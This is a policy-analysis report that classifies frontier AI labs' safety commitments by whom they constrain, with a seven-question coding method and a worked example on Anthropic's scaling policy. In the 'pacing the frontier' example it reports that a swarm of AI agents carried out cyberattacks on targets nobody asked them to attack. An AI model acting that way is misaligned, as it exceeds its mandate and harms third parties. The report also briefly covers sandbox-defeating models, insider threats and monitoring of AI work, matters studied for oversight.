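# Self-Binding and Other-Binding Commitments in Frontier AI Lab Safety Policies

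## What does it mean for a promise to bind its maker or to bind others?

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). Since 2023 these companies have published a good deal about the severe harm future models could do and what ought to happen before such models arrive. Some of this text limits what the lab that wrote it may do. Some would mainly limit other companies, or takes effect only if other companies act too, and some limits nobody. The difference is easy to miss because all these texts use much the same language of commitment and responsibility.

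Most of these texts belong to one of three kinds. One is the scaling policy, a lab's published policy on which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Anthropic wrote one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since replaced, described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

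Sixteen companies made a joint pledge around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company agreed to set thresholds of intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the first scaling policies and later joined Anthropic, quotes the key passage in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

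In a policy submission, a lab tells a government what rules it wants. The submission may be a consultation response, a letter on a bill or a draft law. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its scaling policy, it set itself the goal of publishing a similar document, a roadmap of proposals for a "regulatory ladder" whose rules would tighten as the risks grew.

### Ulysses and the house buyer

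The usual example of a promise that binds its maker comes from book 12 of the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens but knows their song will drive him to his death if he is free to move. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release, then stops their ears with wax. He does beg, but the crew keep rowing and everyone survives. Spinoza compared kings to Ulysses in a passage that opens the chapter on constitutions in Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). He wrote that a wise king tells his judges in advance to disregard any later command of his that breaks established law.

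Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, built a theory of precommitment, or self-binding, around the story of Ulysses tied to the mast. A person who precommits limits his own later choices because he expects to choose badly. *Institutional commitments and democracy* (Sánchez-Cuenca, 1997) describes two ways to do this. One is to remove the option, like a dieter who turns down an invitation to a party full of sweets. The other is to keep the option but attach a penalty to it, like a dieter who authorises his boss to cut his wages by 5 per cent for every kilo he gains in a month. A lab that fears what competition will do to its judgement could in principle use either method, but nobody has yet found a way to make such a commitment hold.

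Ulysses binds himself for his own protection, but people can also bind themselves to gain an advantage over others. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to him. Announcing that he will pay no more than $16,000 doesn't help, because the seller knows that he would. Suppose, though, that he makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than it is worth to him. He would walk away at that price, so a seller who can see the bet does best to accept $16,000. By limiting his own choices, the buyer gets a lower price at the seller's expense.

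The trick is fragile because the seller can look for the third party and offer a small sum to have the bet called off. If no enforceable bet is available, a bargainer may have only reputation to stake, which works only if other people can see both the original position and the final outcome. Likewise, a lab that stakes its reputation on a safety policy needs outsiders to know what it promised and whether it kept that promise, and the second is much harder to find out. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short retrospective from 1993, Schelling mentions that he had recently applied the strategy to problems of self-management, the kind Ulysses faced.

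### Elster's second thoughts

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster applied the image to politics, suggesting that modern democracies use independent central banks and periodic elections much as Ulysses used the mast. He later retracted much of this. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) to his second book on the subject, he credits the change to his friend and mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had remarked, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster calls the remark "too stark" but thinks it is closer to the truth than the idea that self-binding is the essence of making a constitution. He points out that Ulysses, besides binding himself, put wax in the rowers' ears.

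A case from the French Revolution, which Elster describes in *Ulises revisitado*, the Spanish version of an essay on constitutions, shows what he means. In July 1789 Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was sitting, and in September he ordered a regiment from Flanders to march on Paris. The assembly won and, with these threats in mind, wrote a constitution in 1791 that forbade the king to bring any regiment within about 59 kilometres of the legislature unless the legislature requested or allowed it. One party to a conflict was restraining the other, although formally the nation was restraining its own executive, because the king had a veto under the constitution but could not veto the constitution itself.

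Elster's other example is subtler and closer to what companies do. Suppose that 51 per cent of a constituent assembly favours strong property rights but expects to lose its majority soon. The majority writes those rights into the constitution and requires a two-thirds vote to remove them. This binds its own members in a sense, since they too would need two-thirds to change course, but they have no wish to do so, and the people it constrains in practice are their successors.

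Elster still counts the Hungarian assembly of 1989–90 as a real instance of self-binding, because it created a constitutional court with the power to strike down parliament's own laws. The Romanian assembly, in 1991, kept the power to override its court. His doubts concern treating a collective as one large person and the lack of anyone outside it to enforce its commitments. An heir who distrusts himself can put the money into a certificate that he cannot cash for a year, and the bank will hold him to it. A society has almost nothing outside itself that can do the same. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* goes further, arguing that a people needs rules for deciding before it can have a will to bind.

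A company falls somewhere between the heir and the nation. It has a board and a chief executive before it has a safety policy, so somebody can decide on its behalf, and outside courts and regulators could enforce the policy if the company gave them the power to do so. A purely voluntary policy does not give them that power. A company can also contain something like Elster's majority and minority. Anthropic hoped that its scaling policy would work as "an internal forcing function", compelling staff to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, which can be read as leadership binding product teams. Rivals and the public, however, are concerned with whether the company as a whole has fewer options than before.

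Sánchez-Cuenca explains the distinction clearly with two examples. A devout government puts a ban on Sunday trading in the constitution. The government has made the ban hard for itself to repeal, but the ban restricts shopkeepers. Another government adds a constitutional ban on subsidies to public enterprises, which restricts something the government itself would otherwise be tempted to do. Whom a rule binds therefore depends on whose conduct it restricts, not on how hard it is to change.

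A self-binding commitment is a promise that limits what its maker may do, whatever others do. An other-binding demand is a proposed rule or request that mainly or only burdens parties other than the one making it. Neither term implies that the commitment or demand is good or bad. For example, a ban on selling poison to children binds only shopkeepers, and it is a good rule.

### The if-then commitment

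Many of the labs' promises are conditional. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper gives the general form: if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to add them. The level of capability that triggers stronger safeguards is called a capability threshold.

Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The threshold is a model's ability to coach a malicious person through producing and releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon capable of catastrophic damage. He has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and he would set the bar at roughly a 10 per cent chance of success. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help. The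 developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it, which in practice probably means halting further development once the warning signs appear.

Part of the appeal of an if-then commitment is that people who disagree about the danger can agree on it. Those who expect dangerous models soon will expect the safeguards soon, while those who think such models are far-fetched need agree to little more than some testing. The weakness is that it can be hard to tell whether the condition has been met. By February 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its models were close to some of its thresholds, but that it was unclear whether they had crossed them. The main difficulty was in biology, where the models passed most of the quick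 tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but could not show that it was high either.

The if-then form also leaves open who has to comply. A company can adopt such a commitment for itself, or a regulator can impose the same wording on a whole industry. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary versions might include an escape clause. In his draft, a lab could stop complying if somebody who was not complying came close to building more capable models, so the lab's obligations would depend partly on what its rivals do.

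### Whom, how firmly, and what it reveals

People often treat three separate questions about lab promises as one: whom a text constrains, how firmly it constrains them, and what it reveals about its author.

The dispute over Anthropic's 2026 revision was about how firmly a promise binds its maker. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* records that under the original policy the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Nobody disputed that the constraint applied to Anthropic itself. But Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that readers had taken the policy for "binding ourselves to the mast", when the company had always kept the power to revise it and had flagged that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible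 for the impression. One reply in the LessWrong discussion of the piece was that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. The critic has a point, because a promise does little to constrain a company that can revise it at will.

Karnofsky's defence still deserves consideration, because AI changes quickly and a lab that binds itself rigidly may have to spend effort on a safeguard that no longer matters much. Sánchez-Cuenca makes a related point about political rules. Whatever makes a commitment hard to escape also tends to make it hard to adopt, so the most credible commitments are the least likely to be made.

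What a promise reveals is a separate question. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay adapted from a lecture and named like Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. He first tells them to keep him tied, then strains at the ropes and signals them to let him go. Outsiders face a similar problem when they read a lab's policy and then its revision.

Outsiders also cannot infer motives from whom a rule restricts. Schelling's buyer binds himself tightly to get the better of the seller, while a government that closes the shops on Sunday binds only other people and may be entirely sincere. A lab might also promise something it was going to do anyway, and outsiders would learn almost nothing from that promise even though it restricts the lab itself. Economists and political scientists have modeled when a promise that requires sacrifice separates the sincere from the rest,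 and in those models the answer depends on what an insincere lab would have to give up to make the promise.

A lab's statement that "We support strong safety rules" is compatible with nearly any answer to the question of whom it wants to constrain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains several possible answers. The company restricts itself by saying that it will maintain or improve its present protections against helping amateurs make chemical and biological weapons, which it lists among the plans it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do. It also has a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it undertakes to follow only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It would like third parties to decide which frontier developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the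 arguments are good enough. If a government adopted that proposal, it would restrict Anthropic and its large competitors together, with some effort to spare smaller firms. Finally, the company describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments, so missing one doesn't oblige it to do anything in particular.

A commitment can also apply to every lab but constrain only some of them. Karnofsky's Carnegie paper raises, without endorsing it for every case, a rule that nobody may publish the weights of a model that has crossed the weapons threshold. Such a rule could prevent a lab whose business depends on giving its models away from releasing its best one. A lab that keeps its weights on its own servers could sincerely support the rule without changing anything it does.

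## How can one tell whom a commitment constrains?

As the ban on publishing weights suggests, finding out whom a commitment constrains requires knowing something about the companies as well as reading the text carefully. This report's method consists of seven questions. It is new and untested, though most of its parts come from earlier work on how to read rules and company policies.

The method here draws partly on the Institutional Grammar, a scheme political scientists use to break laws and regulations into standard parts. *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2020) divides a rule about conduct into up to six parts: the actor, the action, the circumstances in which the rule applies, whoever or whatever receives the action, a word such as "must" or "may" that sets the strength of the duty, and the consequence of breaking the rule. *IG Parser* (2025), a paper on software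 for this kind of analysis, gives the example that drivers must stop in front of the line when the light is red. Drivers are the actors, stopping is the action, and the red light is the circumstance. The rule is complete even though it states no penalty, because only the actor, the action and the circumstances are essential. Voluntary promises by labs usually take this form too, with no stated penalty.

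This section also draws on *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025), which grades how strongly the wording of OpenAI's scaling policy pushes people towards an action, on a scale that runs from "allow" through "encourage" and "request" to "demand". The paper reports requests to test for a few kinds of danger and no demands. Part of its reasoning is that the policy is physically only a PDF file, but by that standard no voluntary policy could ever demand anything, and the scale could not separate a firm promise from a loose one. It is more useful to look separately at who judges a promise, who can change it and what happens if the lab breaks it.

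Other researchers have scored whole policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Such a score indicates how thorough a policy is but not whom it constrains, since a lab could in principle score well by promising many things it was going to do anyway.

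### Seven questions for a single clause

The questions apply to one clause at a time, meaning one actor, one action and one set of conditions. A policy like Anthropic's mixes unconditional plans with plans that depend on what rivals do, so a single answer for the whole document would be inaccurate.

1. Who must act or refrain?
2. Does the duty depend on what others do?
3. Does it forbid anything the lab would otherwise do?
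4. Who bears the cost, compared with rivals?
5. Who judges whether the lab kept it?
6. Who can change it, and how fast?
7. What follows a breach?

One can tell a commitment's direction, meaning whom it constrains, from the actor, the dependence on others and the cost (questions 1, 2 and 4). The answers to the other four questions show its force.

It can take some work to identify who must act, because the company that writes a text often doesn't have to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated reading of an OpenAI policy proposal, notes that most of the mechanisms the proposal relies on don't exist yet. Policymakers, rather than OpenAI, would have to do much of the work of building them.

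A commitment can depend on what other developers do. For example, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which promises to stop competing with and start helping a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" only if it comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Rivals' actions can also weaken a commitment. Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's 2025 policy left its chief executive free to release models with more dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers had already done so.

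Cost has to be measured in relative terms, because a rule that applies equally to every lab can still change which labs are ahead. A testing requirement that costs every developer $10 million a year would barely affect a lab with billions in revenue, but it might force a start-up to close. If a government orders every lab to adopt a practice that one of them already follows, that lab pays nothing extra.

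Even a drastic promise can lose its force if the company that makes it also judges when it applies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that AI can be built safely, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he adds in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic would lose nearly everything by stopping, so the promise clearly constrains Anthropic itself. But only Anthropic can say what it believes, so an outsider could never show that it had changed its mind and failed to stop.

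It also matters who can change a commitment. One that the chief executive can rewrite overnight is looser than one that needs a board vote and a month's public notice to change. The relevant wording is often elsewhere in the document. In OpenAI's 2025 policy, for example, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the members of the internal safety advisory group, can reject the group's advice and can decide without it, subject to oversight by a board committee. Such clauses determine who makes the final decision under the policy's safety requirements. The consequences of breaking a commitment range from bad press to a fine or a court order, and if the document states no consequence, the analysis should record that.

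### Sorting clauses into classes

The answers on direction sort each clause into one of six classes. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Split the text into clauses, and set aside those that only define a term, set up a committee or describe the world.
2. If a clause concerns the lab's own conduct, check whether falling short would break the lab's word. If it would not, the clause is a public goal: a stated aim with no promise to stop or change course if the lab misses it.
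3. If falling short would break the lab's word, see who else made the promise. A promise by several parties that limits each of them is a mutual commitment.
4. If the lab made the promise alone, see whether it applies, or lapses, depending on what rival labs do. If it does, it is a competitor-contingent commitment. If the lab is bound whatever others do, it is a self-binding commitment.
5. If a clause proposes a law or asks something of other people, compare the burdens. A proposed law that would limit the lab about as much as its rivals is a rule for all. If the burden falls only or mainly on others, the clause is an other-binding demand.

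The answers on force are recorded separately, next to the commitment's class. A single combined score would hide the cases that matter most, such as a promise that is plainly self-binding but has almost no force.

Some clauses are hard to classify, so it helps to decide in advance how to treat them, starting with the verb. "We will" makes a promise, while "we aim to", "we hope to" and "we will strive to" state a goal, unless the text adds something the lab must do if it falls short. In his November essay, Amodei lists voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken and says the company hopes to formalise them over time. Readers can check whether Anthropic took these steps, but formalising them is only a public goal.

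Besides a strong verb, a promise needs an act definite enough that somebody would notice if it didn't happen. When Amodei announced in September 2026 that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called it a great idea and added that "we will do the same", in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Letting evaluators work inside the company is a recognisable act, so this counts as a promise. Altman was responding to a rival, but he didn't make OpenAI's promise conditional on what the rival did next, so it is self-binding. He gave no date or details and said only that there would be more to share soon, which leaves most questions about the promise's force unanswered.

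An escape clause changes the classification of every commitment it covers. If page 3 of a policy makes a firm promise and page 20 allows the lab to drop it when a competitor gets ahead, the promise is competitor-contingent. A proposal for a joint promise counts as a proposed mutual commitment and binds nobody until the other parties sign.

Proposed laws that would force rivals to copy what a lab already does are harder to classify. The lab would have to change little, which suggests that the demand is other-binding. But the law would also stop the lab from giving up the practice later. If the lab has a realistic reason to want that freedom, the proposal can still constrain it as well as its rivals. A lab that already does slow, expensive testing might lose a good deal if a law obliged it to continue, while a lab whose business depends on keeping its weights private has no such reason to want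 the freedom to release them.

If a clause is still ambiguous, readers should adopt the weaker interpretation, because the lab chose the wording and could have made it firmer. This rule is harsh, but it treats every lab equally. Courts often take a similar approach to contracts, interpreting an unclear term against the party that drafted it.

### A worked example: the plan to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed a plan with three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments.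 In November he said the last step also included export controls. The procedure above splits this plan into five clauses.

| Clause | Who must act | Depends on others? | Who bears the cost | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gives embedded evaluators employee-like access | Anthropic | No | Anthropic, until rivals match it | Self-binding commitment |
| Governments make other frontier companies match this | Governments, then rival labs | Yes, on legislation | Mainly rival labs | Other-binding demand |
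| Labs in democracies accept common standards and limits on pace | All frontier labs in democracies | Yes | All of them, perhaps unequally | Proposed mutual commitment, or rule for all if it becomes law |
| Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | Governments, then labs on both sides | Yes | Depends on the terms | Rule for all, if the terms limit American labs too |
| The United States keeps up export controls | The US government and exporters | No | Chinese developers and firms that sell to them | Other-binding demand |

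Only the first of these was a unilateral commitment. Amodei promised ongoing access, much like an employee's, for a team from an outside body such as METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The team would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic has to provide this access whatever its rivals do. It also gives up the freedom to decide case by case what outsiders may see, which it presumably valued. The arrangement takes staff time and risks leaks and embarrassing findings. Anthropic took on these burdens first and alone, though Altman's reply promised to narrow the gap.

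The answers on force are mixed. The evaluators are well placed to judge whether they are getting the access they need. According to the summary of *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), they can publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company can redact only for security, legal, commercial or third-party confidentiality reasons, and the evaluators can say publicly when a redaction mattered.

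In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the critic Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that evaluators working in Anthropic's office would stay independent. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects that an evaluator who does similar work in the same office for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluators earn as much as Anthropic's staff, he argues, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. The right to publish partly answers this objection because it lets evaluators complain publicly, but those who hope to work at Anthropic may choose not to.

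Karpf's argument is stronger on amendment and breach. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, and Karpf replies that they are there only because the government requires it and backs the requirement with heavy fines. Anthropic could withdraw its invitation, and outsiders have no obvious way to enforce a promise made in an essay. The commitment is therefore self-binding. There is fairly good provision for judging it, but very little to stop the company from changing its mind. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

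The promise and the demand that governments make other companies follow suit appear in the same sentence, with the demand in brackets. They involve different actors and impose different burdens, so whom each constrains is a separate question. In Amodei's September wording, the rule would apply to "other frontier companies", and Anthropic had already accepted the burden. That makes the demand other-binding, and it fits Karpf's complaint that Amodei wants the government to impose on everyone what Anthropic already does.

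By November, embedded evaluators had gone from a promise by Anthropic to a proposed rule for all. Amodei listed them among five principles for legislation on frontier AI, together with risk assessments, testing and audits, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. He described Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards following that framework voluntarily, which implies that the law would cover Anthropic too. Such a law would give Anthropic's promise the outside enforcement it lacked, but it would also end the company's freedom to withdraw.

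The joint limits on pace are a proposal, and Anthropic doesn't promise to slow down alone in the plan's second step. Parekh reports that Amodei wanted regulation to cover every American frontier lab, so that none would lose ground by slowing down, along with voluntary standards and an antitrust waiver. The waiver would address a concern Felstead (2026) raised in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

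Whether these limits would burden Anthropic as much as its rivals depends on their design. A cap on how fast each lab may improve its models would tend to preserve the existing order, which favors the leading lab, and Karpf thought that was Anthropic at the time. Amodei preferred a set of checkpoints. For example, a model that can defeat common sandboxing, the sealed environments in which companies test their systems, would need certified alignment properties before release. The leading lab would reach such a checkpoint first and have to wait while others caught up. In terms of burden, checkpoints therefore have a better claim than a cap to be a rule for all, even though a cap sounds just as even-handed.

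Coordination with authoritarian governments could take several forms, and Parekh lists four possible agreements with Beijing that Amodei considered. A ban on using AI for biological weapons was feasible, while testing before release through a global standards body would be hard to enforce. A speed limit on self-improving AI, modelled on Cold War arms control treaties, was only just possible, and a full pause was unlikely any time soon. Governments would have to negotiate all four. The speed limit and the pause would restrict Anthropic's main business, but the weapons ban would prevent little that it wants to do.

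September's short list of steps did not include export controls, but Parekh's summary shows that Amodei argued for them elsewhere in the essay. He wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to crack down on smuggling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, names three bills that Amodei backed in November: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. These controls burden Chinese developers and the companies that want to sell to them. Anthropic, which sells models, gives up little, so this is an other-binding demand. It may still be good policy. Amodei argues that democracies can safely slow down only while they are ahead, and if he is right, their restraint depends on restricting others.

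### Testing whether two readers agree

Another reader might sort these clauses differently. Karpf says that nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally, and that people who think of him as the good man of AI find responsible leadership in it, while people who think he is a huckster find more huckstering. A sorting method would be of little use if it gave his admirers and his critics different results.

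The standard check is to have two people, the coders, independently classify the same clauses using only the written rules, then compare their results. Ideally, the coders would have opposite opinions of the labs and would see letters in place of company names wherever the rest of the text doesn't identify the company.

The share of clauses on which the coders agree is a poor measure by itself, because two people who guessed at random would still agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the share to expect by chance, then

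κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>).

Kappa divides the coders' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders agreed no more often than chance would predict.

In an invented example, two coders each sort 100 clauses into three classes, for simplicity. The first marks 60 clauses as self-binding, 20 as other-binding and 20 as public goals. The second marks 50, 30 and 20. If each had assigned these labels at random, both would have chosen "self-binding" for 0.60 × 0.50 = 30 per cent of the clauses, "other-binding" for 0.20 × 0.30 = 6 per cent, and "public goal" for 0.20 × 0.20 = 4 per cent, which makes 40 per cent agreement by chance. If the coders in fact agree on 80 clauses, kappa is (0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.67, so they achieved two thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance. A common rule of thumb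 calls anything from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, though the bands are arbitrary.

Correcting for chance agreement can lower the figure considerably. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies on their 2023 pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Two of them independently gave a yes or no on 480 items and agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent. The final scores were "yes" a little over half the time. If both scorers had said yes at about that rate, they would have agreed on about half the items by chance, and kappa, the corrected figure, would be roughly 0.51.

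Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly everything falls into one class. If each coder marks 95 clauses out of 100 as self-binding and they agree on 92, chance alone would give 90.5 per cent agreement, and kappa is only 0.16. It is therefore best to publish the full table of both coders' choices alongside kappa. It also helps to calculate kappa separately for each of the seven questions, since it could be high for the classes even if it is very low for a particular question. Where the coders disagree, they should use their original answers to calculate kappa before discussing which answer to adopt.

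### What would the lab have done anyway?

The coders are most likely to disagree about whether a commitment forbids anything the lab would otherwise do. The other six questions can be answered from the text or from facts about the companies, but this one requires guessing what the lab would have done without the commitment. Even full agreement between coders would not show that they guessed correctly, because they may share the same assumption.

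Several kinds of evidence can improve a guess about whom a commitment constrains. The simplest is what the lab did before it made the promise. If it had already tested every model for two years and then promised to test every model, the promise changed little at first. Commercial incentives matter too, because a promise not to do something is more likely to restrict a company if doing it would be profitable than if it would lose money. Internal plans, budgets and launch schedules are better evidence still, provided they date from before the company had any reason to impress outsiders, but they rarely become public except through lawsuits, leaks or securities filings. A scheduled launch that was delayed because a safeguard wasn't ready is about the clearest evidence possible.

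Comparing a lab with rivals that made no such promise can mislead. Labs that promise more may differ from the others to begin with. A successful promise may also change how rivals behave, an effect Amodei calls the race to the top. He says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take much more interest in it. If he is right, researchers who compared the lab with those rivals would find little difference and might conclude that the promise had done nothing.

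If a safety practice helps Anthropic hire, that benefit offsets some of its drawbacks, and even a purely selfish company might adopt it. Embedded evaluators could be such a practice. They expose the company to unwelcome findings, but they may also attract researchers who care about safety, so it is uncertain whether Anthropic would have adopted them if it had cared only about winning.

Companies could supply much of the missing evidence themselves. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly on their pledges, for instance six months later, partly to show whether the pledges changed what they did. Labs have an incentive to exaggerate that change, so they would need to support their reports with documents.

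Until then, one can honestly answer only "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", with a note of the evidence. To test a conclusion drawn from a set of commitments, one can count the doubtful ones first as "yes" and then as "no", and check whether the conclusion holds both times. A wrong guess has a limited effect for a lab's own promises, because the answer changes a commitment's force but not its class. The effect can be greater for proposed laws, because the extra burden a law places on a lab also depends on what the lab would have done without it. A wrong guess can therefore lead one to misclassify a rule for all as an other-binding demand.

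The answer can also change over time. A promise to accept embedded evaluators constrains a lab very little in a year when they find nothing its managers would want to hide. The same promise could constrain it heavily in the week before a major launch, if the evaluators found a serious fault and wanted to publish it.

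## What does Anthropic's scaling policy bind Anthropic to do?

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. The first four include a promise to hold back any model that lacks adequate safeguards. The last five, beginning with version 3.0 in February 2026, keep that promise only for certain situations involving competitors. The policy suits the method because the same seven questions apply to both the firm promise and the text that replaced it.

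### The old promise and its escape clause

Version 1 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2 and meant for more capable models. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't have the next level's safeguards ready in time. But it left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details later, so it had promised to meet some standards it hadn't yet written.

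The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from October 2024, was more exact. Anthropic could deploy or even store a model only if the model was well short of the capability thresholds, or if it had passed one and Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirmed that the model needed nothing stricter. If a model turned out to need safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic had to act promptly in the meantime.

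Taken alone, this commitment is self-binding and demanding, since it could stop a lab from selling its best product. But version 2 of the policy included an escape clause, which Karnofsky points to in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards while publicly admitting the danger and pressing the US government to act. Under the sorting rules, the clause makes the promise competitor-contingent. OpenAI's policy has a comparable clause.

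The old promise was still much stronger than what followed, because it required Anthropic to stop by default and released it from that duty only if its rivals behaved badly enough. The current policy lets Anthropic go ahead unless its rivals are far behind or are all being careful.

Anthropic also judged its own compliance. According to a participant in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff wrote a report arguing that a new model fell short of the thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then approved or rejected the report. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted to several lapses under version 1. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. The company thought the lapses posed minimal danger,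 and in version 2 it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Outsiders know about these lapses only because Anthropic disclosed them, but a company that writes its own rules can also respond to a breach by relaxing them.

Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing a model. It reasoned that the danger from biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of users having access without safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. That may well be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 into effect and had to meet it.

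Anthropic says the promise led it to develop better classifiers to comply with ASL-3. These programs screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. The company also found that it could run the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, so this episode provides little evidence about whether it would have kept the promise if the cost had been high.

### What Anthropic will do and what it thinks everyone should do

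Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, includes a table of four capability thresholds. For each threshold, the table lists Anthropic's own plans separately from what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do. The two nearly match for some thresholds but differ widely for others.

Anthropic's own commitments and its recommendations for the industry are similar for known types of chemical and biological weapons. Both apply to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons. Anthropic promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones and rewards for people who find jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards). The industry standard specifies a result instead of a list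 of measures. A developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its models or stealing them. Anthropic expects to meet this standard too, but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

The commitment in the middle column of this row is self-binding. Since Anthropic already had the protections, the promise mainly stops it from weakening them, and would constrain the company only if weaker protections became attractive. Compliance is also hard to check. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that it had not noticed earlier. If the gap left the protections weaker than promised, Anthropic was violating the commitment for months without knowing it. The public learned of the gap because another clause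 of the policy requires the company to report such problems.

The columns are far apart in the row on automated research, which concerns models that speed up the development of AI itself. The industry standard is very demanding:

- Not even a team backed by a leading state should become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. This probably requires the fourth of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND.
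- Malicious insiders should get no significant help either, and the controls have to cover the chief executive.
- The developer should show that its models haven't been trained, even by accident, to have dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

Anthropic's own plan for that row is a list of projects. It will pursue "moonshot" security research, log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, and test its models systematically for bad tendencies. It will make its internal search for jailbreaks better than the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them, and it will publish its progress, subject to outside review. A lab could do all of this and still be far from RAND's fourth level. Anthropic does not promise anywhere in the plan to stop if it falls short of the industry standard.

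The plan commits Anthropic to less than its wording suggests. It begins with "We will", but according to a footnote, the middle column only summarises commitments made elsewhere. Most of these projects appear in Anthropic's safety roadmap, so they are only public goals.

### Reports, reviewers and amendments

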